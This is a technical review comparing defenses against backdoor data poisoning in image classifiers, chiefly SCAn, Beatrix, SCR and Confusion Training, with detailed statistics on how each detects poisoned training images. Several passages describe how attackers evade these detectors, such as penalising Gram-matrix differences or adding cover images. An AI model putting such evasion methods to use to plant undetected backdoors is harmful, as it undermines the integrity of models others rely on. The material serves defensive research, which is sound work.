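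The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together, which requires control over the training. Tang and colleagues' attacker lacks that control, and so, apparently, does the attacker in Ma and colleagues' own threat model, who can alter the training data but has no direct access to the model. Ma and colleagues also tested ISSBA, an attack that requires only poisoned data. It uses a ready-made encoder to hide a short string in each image as faint noise.

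### The objections to SCAn

Ma and colleagues object that SCAn relies on a difference of means and assumes Gaussian representations, and that its power depends on the share of poisoned images.

The Beatrix paper argues that dynamic triggers make the means of attack and genuine images less distinct. It illustrates this with a plot of a target class along its first two principal components, where the two groups overlap. As with TaCT, the plot can't rule out a gap between the groups in the directions it omits.

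If the means did coincide, D would be zero and dividing the class correctly would give a J of zero. SCAn could not separate attack images from genuine ones, but it might still flag the class. Suppose half of a class's 1,000 images are attack images with the same mean as the rest but twice the standard deviation along one direction. Cutting the class in half along that direction gives a J of about 1,430, compared with 637 for a clean class. In the earlier six-class example, J* would be about 27, far above the threshold.

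Using a different trigger for each image also doesn't necessarily bring the means together. In the SCR paper, Yang and colleagues tested both detectors on ISSBA, which they call SSBA. SCAn found 95.9% of the attack images on CIFAR-10, 99.6% on CIFAR-100 and 97.1% on Tiny ImageNet, with an FPR that rounds to zero. Beatrix found 87.9%, 6.3% and 87.9%. Ma and colleagues got the opposite ranking on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where SCAn named the target class in 8 of 20 networks and Beatrix in 17. The results show that SCAn can detect triggers that vary from image to image, but they don't settle which detector is better against this attack, because the papers used different datasets and one counted images while the other counted networks.

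To check the Gaussian assumption, Ma and colleagues applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to each feature. The test compares a feature's sorted values with those expected from a normal distribution. It rejected normality for about 60% of the features at the 5% level. If every feature were normal, it would reject only about 5% of them, so the assumption is clearly false, as one would expect in a network with ReLU layers.

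But the test doesn't measure how much the error matters to SCAn. The formula J = N·q(1 − q)·D² holds for data of any shape. The shape affects the J that a clean class gets from an arbitrary cut. This baseline is 0.64 per image for a bell curve and 0.75 for values spread evenly over an interval with the same variance. If all the classes had the second shape, their J values and the median would rise together, leaving J* nearly unchanged.

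Non-normality causes problems when its form differs between classes, but even then the effect can be modest. In the six-class example, a clean class with evenly spread values would have a J of 750 and a J* of about 3.6, which is about half the threshold.

Ma and colleagues' own results also suggest that non-normality alone doesn't make SCAn fail. SCAn identified the target in 165 of 172 GTSRB networks and 37 of 40 CIFAR-10 networks that had source-agnostic backdoors with fixed triggers. Ma and colleagues don't report a normality test for these networks, but the architecture was the same, so the networks' features were probably not normal either.

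The objection about the share of poisoned images is correct, as the factor q(1 − q) shows. It matters most online. Beatrix compares each image only with clean ones, so unlike SCAn, it can judge the first attack image.

### Correlations between features

Beatrix works on a layer's feature maps. Such a layer has n channels, each of which measures the strength of one feature at m positions in the image, so its output v is a table with n rows and m columns. The Gram matrix of v is

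G = vvᵀ.

Beatrix computes the entry for two channels by multiplying their values at each position and adding up the products. The entry is large when both channels have large values at the same positions.

Take a layer with two channels and two positions. In the clean images, both channels are strong in the same place, so their values are either (1, 3) and (1, 3) or (3, 1) and (3, 1), equally often. In the attack images, they are strong in different places, so the values are either (1, 3) and (3, 1) or (3, 1) and (1, 3). Averaged over each set of images, every value in the table is 2, so a comparison of means finds no difference. The Gram matrices do differ:

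| | Channel 1 with itself | Channel 2 with itself | Channel 1 with channel 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every clean image | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Every attack image | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Beatrix also computes higher-order forms,

Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p),

where the powers apply to each number separately. High orders give more weight to the strongest activations. At p = 4, the entry for the two channels is 9.0 in a clean image and 3.6 in an attack image, a wider relative gap than 10 to 6. Ma and colleagues found little benefit beyond the fourth order and used orders one to four in their comparisons. For a layer with 512 channels, that gives 525,312 distinct entries per image.

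The "Beatrix" Resurrections explains the method's advantage with the identity E[rrᵀ] = μμᵀ + S, where r is a random vector with mean μ and covariance S. The average Gram matrix can therefore reveal a change in the covariance even if the mean stays the same. The identity describes an average over many images, but Beatrix has to judge each image separately. It can do so in the example because each image has two positions, which is enough to show whether the features coincide. If a layer had only one position, each entry of the Gram matrix would be the product of two activations, and for non-negative activations the higher-order Gram matrices would all equal the first-order one. Part of Beatrix's advantage may therefore come from using feature maps, while SCAn uses a single vector per image.

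### From deviations to a verdict

The defender starts with a few clean images per class, 30 by default. For each Gram entry, Beatrix finds the median and the MAD over the clean images of the class. It accepts any value between

low = median − 10·MAD and high = median + 10·MAD.

For a bell curve, this range extends 6.7 standard deviations in each direction. The image's deviation score is the average contribution of all the entries. An entry s contributes nothing if it is inside the range, (low − s)/low if it is below, and (s − high)/high if it is above. In the example, if the clean images varied slightly and the range for the two channels were 9 to 11, an attack image's value of 6 would contribute 0.33, and the image's first-order score would be 0.11.

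To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out some of the clean images and scores them against the rest. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these scores should flag about 5% of clean inputs.

The median and the MAD are less sensitive to outliers than the mean and variance, which matters with so few images. When Ma and colleagues replaced them with the mean and variance, Beatrix identified the target class in only five of ten CIFAR-10 networks, down from all ten. With the robust statistics, Beatrix could identify the infected class from eight clean images per class, or from 30 images of which up to five were contaminated.

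To decide which class is infected, Beatrix divides the images assigned to each class into two groups according to their deviation scores. It then compares the groups' representations with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a test that doesn't assume a particular distribution. The test uses a kernel, a function that measures how close two points are:

k(x, x′) = exp(−β·‖x − x′‖²).

The squared MMD is the average kernel value within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. It is zero if the groups have the same distribution. In the example, with β = 1/8, the averages are 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between them, so the squared MMD is 0.40 even though the means are identical.

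Beatrix uses a regularised version, RMMD, meant for small or unequal groups:

R = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² − λ_P‖μ_P‖² − λ_Q‖μ_Q‖².

Here μ_P and μ_Q are the two groups' averages in the space that the kernel defines, the squared distance between them is the squared MMD, and λ_P and λ_Q set the size of the penalties. Beatrix then compares R across classes as SCAn compares J, using the median, the MAD and the same threshold of e². Like SCAn, it therefore requires most classes to be clean. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison fails when every class is a target, although the raw values of R remain high.

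### The comparison with SCAn

Ma and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged items that are poisoned, and recall is another name for the TPR. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The online test uses 4,000 images, half of them triggered.

| Backdoor | Setting | GTSRB: SCAn | GTSRB: Beatrix | CIFAR-10: SCAn | CIFAR-10: Beatrix |
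| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed trigger | Offline | 96.2% | 96.8% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Fixed trigger | Online | 91.4% | 98.1% | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| Dynamic | Offline | 36.9% | 91.1% | 47.1% | 90.9% |
| Dynamic | Online | 75.3% | 99.8% | 33.0% | 97.2% |

The two detectors perform almost equally well offline against fixed triggers. Beatrix identified the right class in three more of the 172 GTSRB networks and one more of the 40 CIFAR-10 networks.

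The abstract reports an F1 score of 91.1% for Beatrix against dynamic triggers, compared with 36.9% for the state of the art. The 36.9% is SCAn's offline score on GTSRB, the best among the other detectors that identify the infected class, but MNTD, which only classifies whole models as infected or clean, reached 69.4% on the same dataset. Beatrix still did much better than SCAn on GTSRB. It identified the target in 41 of 43 networks and wrongly flagged six clean classes, while SCAn identified it in 19 and wrongly flagged 41. On CIFAR-10, Beatrix identified the target in all ten networks tested, but a detector that misses the target in a quarter of networks on average would also get all ten right about one time in 18.

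These results don't establish that SCAn failed because the means were too close. Ma and colleagues also tested a version of Beatrix that compares the two groups by Mahalanobis distance instead of RMMD. On GTSRB, it identified the target in 33 of 43 networks, compared with 19 for SCAn. The means evidently differed in many of these networks, so SCAn may have failed partly because it had trouble finding the two groups. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis version identified only one of ten targets, which is much stronger support for the objection to comparing means. However, if the covariance was estimated from the default 300 clean images, it wasn't invertible, because 300 images are too few for 512 coordinates.

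Indistinct means also can't fully explain SCAn's low online score on CIFAR-10. The precision and recall imply that SCAn flagged about 29% of triggered images and 45% of clean ones, but a detector that couldn't tell the groups apart would flag both equally often. Something else in the online procedure, or in Ma and colleagues' reimplementation of it, must have made SCAn flag clean images more often.

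Beatrix is much faster than SCAn at online detection. It took about 35 microseconds per image on one graphics card, while SCAn took 13.6 seconds because it updates its model of the class after every input. At that speed, SCAn would need about 15 hours for the 4,000 test images.

An attacker who controls training can weaken Beatrix by adding a penalty for any difference between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of genuine target images. On CIFAR-10, a moderate penalty reduced Beatrix's TPR to 51.7% at an FPR of 1%. The attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time, and ordinary accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 94.5% for a clean network. Ma and colleagues stress that a stronger penalty ruins the model's accuracy, but an attacker may not need one if about half of the triggered images already go undetected. The same penalty was less effective on GTSRB, where Beatrix's TPR was 93.6%.

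Clean-label poisoning is a further problem for Beatrix. In *Checkerboard*, Yang and colleagues report anomaly scores for the target class of 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.53 on IN-100, well below the detection threshold of 7.39. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found Beatrix ineffective for semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. That result is weaker evidence against Beatrix itself, because the adaptation grouped each picture under the class that covered the most pixels, even if the backdoor affected another part of the picture.

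### Beatrix on source-specific backdoors

Ma and colleagues list source-specific backdoors among those that Beatrix can detect, but they publish no test of it on one. Their closest test uses a composite attack on CIFAR-10, in which a mixture of an aeroplane and a car makes the network predict "bird". Beatrix detected 92.1% of these images at a false positive rate of 5%. Like a source-specific backdoor, this one depends on the content of the image, but the combination of objects is itself the trigger. The test therefore doesn't show how Beatrix handles a separate trigger that works on only one class.

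The SCR paper includes the missing test, using the same TaCT attacks as for SPECTRE. Yang and colleagues also tested SAM-Beatrix, which applies Beatrix to a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation. This training method favours weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, and is meant to amplify the activations that a backdoor causes.

| Dataset | Attack images | Beatrix: TPR / FPR | SAM-Beatrix: TPR / FPR |
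| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 46.5% / 2.7% | 91.0% / 5.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 3.2% / 4.2% | 17.6% / 5.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 35.0% / 5.2% | 79.0% / 5.0% |

On CIFAR-100, Beatrix did no better than random flagging. It flagged about eight attack images and roughly 2,100 clean ones. Even on CIFAR-10, only about a quarter of the images it flagged were attack images.

Cover images probably account for some of this. Three of the 12 attacks that Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 use cover images, and Beatrix had its three lowest detection rates on those. But the dataset matters too. On CIFAR-100, Beatrix found only 26.5% of the images poisoned with BadNets, which uses no cover images, so its failure on TaCT there can't be attributed to source-specificity alone.

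Beatrix's performance also varies between papers. WaNet, an attack that warps images slightly, is one of the three with cover images. Ma and colleagues report a TPR of 89.9% against it on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5%, while Yang and colleagues report 58.4% at an FPR of 4.6%. Ma and colleagues screened inputs to a finished model, whereas Yang and colleagues searched a training set. The attackers in Yang and colleagues' tests had no control over training.

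The SAM-Beatrix results suggest that how the defender trains the network also matters. The higher FPR may explain some of the improvement on CIFAR-10, but about 2% more false alarms are unlikely to explain a rise in the TPR from 46.5% to 91.0%. Only a provider who trains the network can take advantage of this, although Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix to screen inputs to a finished model received from someone else.

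## Reruns of SCAn and a per-sample alternative

Yang and colleagues also ran SCAn on the poisoned datasets they used for Beatrix, and it missed TaCT on all three. They trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and gave 30 clean images per class to every detector that needs them. The table summarises SCAn's results across all the attacks they tested.

| Dataset | Attacks tested | Attacks for which SCAn named the target class | TPR on those attacks | Average TPR, all attacks |
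| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 5 | 90.0% to 100% | 40.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9 | 6 | 95.6% to 99.8% | 65.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 9 | 6 | 96.7% to nearly 100% | 65.7% |

SCAn either did very well or failed. The averages count each failure as zero, and no single attack had a TPR near 40%. When SCAn named the right class, its FPR rounded to 0.00%, which on CIFAR-10 means at most two clean images were flagged. The difficulty is in choosing the class. The 0.00% excludes the failures, and a detector that names a wrong class flags clean images in it.

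When SCAn identifies the right class, its few errors within that class are mostly missed attack images. Against Blended (the faint overlay called Blend earlier) on CIFAR-10, it missed 18 of the 500 attack images, or 3.6%, and misplaced at most two of about 5,000 genuine ones. SCAn cuts midway between the two groups' means, so if both groups had the same spread, it would have misplaced the same share of genuine images, about 180. The attack images were evidently more scattered than the genuine ones, contrary to the assumption that both groups vary in the same way.

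SCAn missed TaCT, Adap-Blend and BAAT, a clean-label attack that uses natural attributes of an image as its trigger, on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 it also missed BadNets and three others, all with 1% of the training set poisoned. It found only one of the seven attacks at 1%, but all four at 5%. One of those four was COMBAT, a clean-label attack that altered half of the target class's images. This pattern suggests that the amount of poison affected detection, but doesn't prove it, because different attacks ran at different rates.

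On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, every attack that SCAn detected had at least doubled the size of the target class. TaCT added 250 images to a class of 500 on CIFAR-100 and 200 to a class of 500 on Tiny ImageNet. Since J grows with class size, it rose less from size alone under TaCT than under the attacks SCAn detected. Adap-Blend also doubled its target class on CIFAR-100, but SCAn missed it, so class size doesn't fully explain which attacks SCAn detected.

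Cover images aren't enough to defeat SCAn either. The WaNet tests used twice as many cover images as attack images, and SCAn still found 90.0% to 99.8% of the attack images on the three datasets.

Yang and colleagues describe these scores as means over ten runs, but every TPR they print for SCAn corresponds to a whole number of images in a single training set. The 96.4% for Blended, for example, is exactly 482 of 500. Their own detector's scores also correspond to whole numbers of images. A mean over ten runs would do so by chance only about one time in ten. The printed figures may therefore come from single runs, so I would give SCAn's three misses on TaCT less weight than 30 independent failures.

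### Other runs on TaCT

Qi and colleagues reran SCAn with ResNet18 networks and 2,000 clean images. On GTSRB, it found all of the TaCT images in three runs, and retraining on the cleaned data cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, it found none, and the attack's success rate after retraining was still 98.0%.

SCAn flagged 1.6% of the clean images in that CIFAR-10 test, so it must have flagged at least one wrong class. It had flagged 2.4% of CIFAR-10 when no poison was present, so these false alarms are not evidence that it detected the attack.

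The amount of poison may help explain the difference between the two datasets. Qi and colleagues used 150 attack images on CIFAR-10, or 3% of the target class, and about 196 on GTSRB, which would be 18% of an average-sized class.

The plain source-specific attack in *CASSOCK* is essentially TaCT, and SCAn flagged it in just over 60% of the poisoned datasets. BackdoorBench includes code for SCAn but doesn't seem to have a score for it on TaCT.

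*Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024), the source of SAM-Beatrix, reports SCAn's results on six attacks. TaCT is not among them, but the results help show how the amount of poisoned data affects detection. The F1 scores imply that 5% of the training images were poisoned. With ordinary training, SCAn found between 88.9% and 100% of the attack images for each attack. For Adap-Blend, which SCAn missed in all of Yang and colleagues' tests at poisoning rates of 1% or less, it found 99.8%, with an FPR of 13.5%.

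Sharpness-aware training removed those false alarms and raised SCAn's TPR on Blended from 88.9% to 99.6%, but it lowered the TPR on BadNets from 97.8% to 91.2%. Training the network differently might help SCAn against TaCT as it helped Beatrix, but nobody appears to have tried it.

### Comparing the conditions

The table compares the original TaCT tests with the later tests whose conditions are known in most detail. For GTSRB, q is the value for a target class of average size.

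| Test | Attack images | q | Network | Clean images | SCAn's result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 8 layers | 1,000 | No false alarms at a TPR of 99.5% |
| Tang and colleagues, GTSRB | 800 | 0.47 | 8 layers | 1,000 | Class FPR of 0.19% at a TPR of 99.5% |
| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 0.03 | ResNet18 | 2,000 | Missed |
| Qi and colleagues, GTSRB | 196 | 0.18 | ResNet18 | 2,000 | Found |
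| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.17 | ResNet-18 | 300 | Missed |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 250 | 0.33 | ResNet-18 | 3,000 | Missed |
| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.29 | ResNet-18 | 6,000 | Missed |

The attack fraction can't explain the sharpest conflict. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both used 2% attack images and 3% cover images. The target class scored higher than the clean classes in nearly all of the 320 infected networks that Tang and colleagues trained.

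Different scoring may explain part of the conflict. Tang and colleagues measure how well J* ranks the infected class above the others, while Yang and colleagues count a success only if SCAn flags the class. If the target class had the highest J* but fell below the preset threshold, only Tang and colleagues' scoring would count it as a success. No one has published the J* values needed to check whether this happened.

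The number of clean images is the next possible explanation. SCAn can't estimate an invertible covariance for 512 coordinates from 300 images. Two later tests on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. Qi and colleagues' SCAn found all 150 BadNets images, while Yang and colleagues' SCAn missed BadNets with 500 poisoned images on the same type of network. The same thing happened with LC, a clean-label attack that blurs a class's natural features. SCAn found it with 150 poisoned images and 2,000 clean ones, but missed it with 500 poisoned images and 300 clean ones. Something made SCAn less effective in the tests where it missed the attacks, and the size of the clean set is the most visible difference.

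But Qi and colleagues also used a lower threshold of e, or 2.72, and the two teams may have taken representations from different layers. SCAn can work with a small clean set, as it found five attacks on CIFAR-10 with 300 clean images. It also missed TaCT even with 2,000 clean images on CIFAR-10, 3,000 on CIFAR-100 and 6,000 on Tiny ImageNet, all of which should be enough for 512 coordinates.

They would not be enough if SCAn ran on the layer that Yang and colleagues chose for their own detector. That layer is the flattened output of ResNet-18's last convolutional block, which has 8,192 values in the usual CIFAR version of the network. A covariance matrix of that size would be singular on all three datasets. BackdoorBench lets the user choose the layer, so two reruns of the same code could differ solely because they used different layers.

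The number of classes better explains the results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. SCAn looks for a split in the space that the clean identities span, which has at most 10 dimensions on CIFAR-10 but up to 100 and 200 on the larger datasets. Each class in those two datasets also has only 500 images. With more directions and fewer images, the splitting loop has more chance patterns to fit, which raises J in the clean classes.

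The next table estimates how much this matters. The middle column gives Chevet's limit on J for a clean Gaussian class. The last column gives J for a correct split of the TaCT target class, using the separations of 3.5, 2.5 and 2.9 standard deviations inferred from SPECTRE's errors.

| Dataset | Upper limit for a clean class | Target class, correct split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,550 | 10,200 |
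| CIFAR-100 | 780 | 1,040 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,020 | 1,200 |

On CIFAR-10 the target should stand out clearly if the covariance is good. On the other two datasets it exceeds the limit by at most a third, and natural differences between classes could easily hide that margin. This is an inference from idealised formulas and rough separations. No experiment has varied the number of classes while holding everything else fixed.

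The clearest evidence that TaCT itself is hard for SCAn comes from Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, where eight of the attacks used 150 poisoned images. SCAn found at least 93% of the poison in each of the five attacks without cover images, but none in the three with them (TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend). The network type, clean set and amount of poison were the same for all eight, so neither a small q nor a poor covariance estimate can explain the difference. The attacks also differ in their triggers, but the pattern of results suggests that the cover images are responsible. They presumably reduce the distance D, as intended, and SCAn needs a D of about 4.7 when q is 0.03.

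In the same series, SCAn had a TPR of 87.7% against WaNet, again with cover images but with 5% of the training set poisoned. The most likely explanation for all these results is that cover images make the target class harder to recognise and a larger attack fraction makes it easier, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. That doesn't explain why SCAn failed on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 attack images. The small clean set, the threshold and the choice of layer are all still possible causes of that failure.

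### Comparing each image with its own reconstruction

SCAn uses one description of the ordinary variation of images for all classes. Yang and colleagues' detector, SCR (Semantic Counterfactual Residualization), instead takes each image separately and calculates how much of its representation can be explained by clean images of the same class.

Let h be the representation of an image and h₁, …, h_K the representations of the K clean images with the same label. SCR finds the weights α₁, …, α_K that minimise

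‖h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ‖² + λ‖α‖²,

where no weight may be negative and the weights must add up to 1. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted average of real clean images. The λ term discourages SCR from putting all the weight on one of them. What remains, the residual r = h − Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, is the part of the representation that the clean images can't reproduce.

Suppose the first coordinate of a two-number representation records the angle of a road sign and the second responds to the trigger. Two clean images lie at (0, 0) and (10, 0). If λ is zero, a genuine image at (7, 0) gets weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so its residual is (0, 0). An attack image at (7, 3) gets the same weights, and its residual is (0, 3), which contains only the trigger. If SCR had subtracted the class mean (5, 0) instead, the residuals would have been (2, 0) and (2, 3), and the attack image's residual would still include the angle as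 well as the trigger.

Real residuals are never this clean. Thirty images can't reproduce everything that varies within a class, so genuine images also have large residuals. SCR therefore looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. For each class it uses expectation-maximisation to fit

p(r) = (1 − π)·N(r; 0, I) + π·N(r; u, I),

where π is the share of shifted images, u is their common shift and I is the identity matrix. The first group is anchored at zero, where the residuals of genuine images should be centred, so SCR has to find only one mean instead of SCAn's two.

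The remaining steps turn the fitted shift into a verdict:

1. Divide the length of u by the square root of the number of coordinates, which gives one shift strength per class.
2. Subtract the median strength over all classes and divide by the MAD. A class is suspicious if the result exceeds 10.
3. In suspicious classes only, project each residual onto the direction of u.
4. Flag the image if its projection is unusually high compared with those of the clean images.

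For step 4, SCR reconstructs each clean image from the other clean images in its class. With 30 clean images per class, the cut-off is about 2.5 standard deviations above their mean projection. A genuine image should exceed this cut-off about 1% of the time.

SCR keeps SCAn's trusted clean set, its mixture of two populations, and its comparison of each class with the median class. It drops the shared covariance S_ε, the identity vectors and the statistic J. This avoids the matrix inversion that needs so many clean images, but it assumes that the residuals vary equally in every direction.

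The screening step also avoids two of SCAn's problems. The shift strength is a length, so it doesn't automatically grow with class size. The step also flags only unusually large values, whereas SCAn takes an absolute value and can also flag an unusually compact class. The thresholds are similar. SCR leaves out the factor 1.4826, so its threshold of 10 corresponds to about 6.7 robust standard deviations, compared with 7.39 for SCAn.

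A backdoor confined to one source class may even help SCR. All the attack images then show the same kind of object, and clean images of the target class can't reproduce whatever the network has retained of that object, so the residuals of the attack images should point in roughly the same direction.

### What SCR catches and what it discards

SCR detected 99.8% of the TaCT images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Its lowest TPR in the 30 tests was 98.2%. It flagged no classes on the unpoisoned datasets.

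The FPRs for TaCT are 5.94%, 0.98% and 0.56%, which look modest until one converts them into images:

| Dataset | Attack images flagged | Clean images flagged | Genuine images in the target class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 998 of 1,000 | about 2,900 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 of 250 | about 490 | 500 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 of 200 | about 560 | 500 |

Between two thirds and three quarters of the images that SCR flagged were clean. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a defender who knew the target class and discarded all of it would have removed every attack image and about as many clean images as SCR flagged.

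SCR probably didn't discard the whole target class. Yang and colleagues retrained networks on the CIFAR-100 data that SCR kept. Average accuracy on the target class was 86.3%, compared with 89.9% when they removed exactly the poisoned images. If this average includes TaCT, it is too high for SCR to have removed nearly all the genuine target images under that attack. Many of the false alarms must then be in other classes, perhaps those that contain the cover images. On Tiny ImageNet, some false alarms are certainly in other classes, because the target class has only 500 genuine images.

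This cleaning removed the backdoors. Their average success rate after retraining was 0.54% on CIFAR-10 and lower on the other two datasets. Removing the same number of images from each class at random left the success rate at 59.6% or more. After the cleaning, overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a network trained on unpoisoned data, so a provider with plenty of images might accept the waste.

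Tests with parts of SCR changed or removed show where the detection comes from. The table gives the TPR averaged over all attacks.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Class mean instead of reconstruction | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Average of the five nearest clean images | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Single nearest clean image | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
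| Length of residual instead of direction | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

The class-mean version is the closest to SCAn, since it subtracts the same vector from every image in a class. On CIFAR-10 it reached 90.5%, compared with SCAn's 40.0%, so most of SCR's advantage there comes from how it finds and compares the shifts rather than from the individual reconstructions. On Tiny ImageNet the class-mean version did worse than SCAn, which averaged 65.7%, so the reconstructions are essential there. These averages do not isolate performance on TaCT.

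Without class screening, SCR flagged about half or more of all clean images, although step 4 should have limited this to about 1%. Yang and colleagues explain that SCR fits the direction u to the images under inspection, so it picks up accidental patterns that the separate clean images don't share. The same effect makes the cut-off too low in a poisoned class, which would explain many of the false alarms in the target class.

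### How far to trust the comparison

All of this evidence comes from a recent preprint by SCR's developers, who also chose the test conditions for the competing defenses. They used 30 clean images per class, which is about where SCR's TPR stops improving, but on CIFAR-10 this leaves SCAn with a singular covariance. They did not test road signs or faces, the tasks for which Tang and colleagues designed SCAn. A fair comparison on TaCT would include GTSRB and give SCAn at least the 1,000 clean images it had originally.

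The clean set also becomes harder to obtain as the number of classes grows. Thirty images per class is 0.6% of CIFAR-10's training set but 6% of CIFAR-100's and Tiny ImageNet's, and Tiny ImageNet requires 6,000 verified labels. The choice of network matters less, since SCR's average TPR stayed above 98.9% with four different architectures.

SCR assumes that the attacker has one target class. Several targets would raise the median and the MAD, as they do for SCAn. Yang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

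They do include a test of an adaptive attack designed against SCR. An attacker who knows the method could scatter the residuals so that they share no direction, but SCR found at least 98.6% of the Adap-Blend images, which vary in this way. The attacker could also build the trigger from features of the target class, which clean images of that class could reproduce, leaving little residual. *CASSOCK*'s feature-based attacks do roughly this and almost always escaped SCAn, but they aren't among the 12 attacks in SCR's main comparison.

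In the same comparison, AGPD, which examines gradients of the activations, found 95.2% of the TaCT attack images on CIFAR-10 with an FPR of 0.00%, much lower than SCR's. It found none on CIFAR-100. Besides SCR, only Confusion Training, from Qi and colleagues, found more than 80% on all three datasets without being told the target class, with TPRs of 82.7%, 95.2% and 99.5%.

In Confusion Training, the defender continues training the network on the suspect data while mixing in clean images with random wrong labels, which get 19 times the weight of the suspect data. The wrong labels prevent the network from learning what ordinary images look like, but they leave the link between the trigger and the target intact. Images that the network still assigns to their given labels are therefore suspect. In Qi and colleagues' own tests, this method found all the TaCT images on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on GTSRB,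 with FPRs of 1.5% and 2.4%. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, the FPR on CIFAR-10 rose to 16.8%.

Confusion Training uses a version of SCAn's test to decide which classes to search. It also compares one Gaussian with two, but it separates the two groups by the confused network's predictions, so it needs no splitting loop. It then averages the likelihood ratio over the images in the class and applies a fixed threshold of 2. This removes the dependence on class size that complicates J, and the result for one class no longer depends on the others.

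### SCAn outside image classification

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn only on image classifiers. They thought it could also work on other tasks whose representations follow a multivariate normal distribution, such as code analysis, but left this to future research. There seem to be no published tests on code, text or sound since then, though failing to find any is only weak evidence that none exist.

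SCAn would need a different final step to identify the poisoned class in a dataset with only two classes, because its J* is then always about 0.67. Ember, a collection of features from Windows programs labeled malicious or benign, is one such dataset. Qi and colleagues used it to test Confusion Training on poisoned non-image data, and the method found at least 99.8% of the poison.

Speaker identification would be a more natural place to try SCAn. Such a system can have hundreds of classes, and background noise or a poor microphone affects many voices in similar ways. Speech researchers already compare recordings using the same model of identity plus variation, so a defender would mainly need to add the test for two populations.
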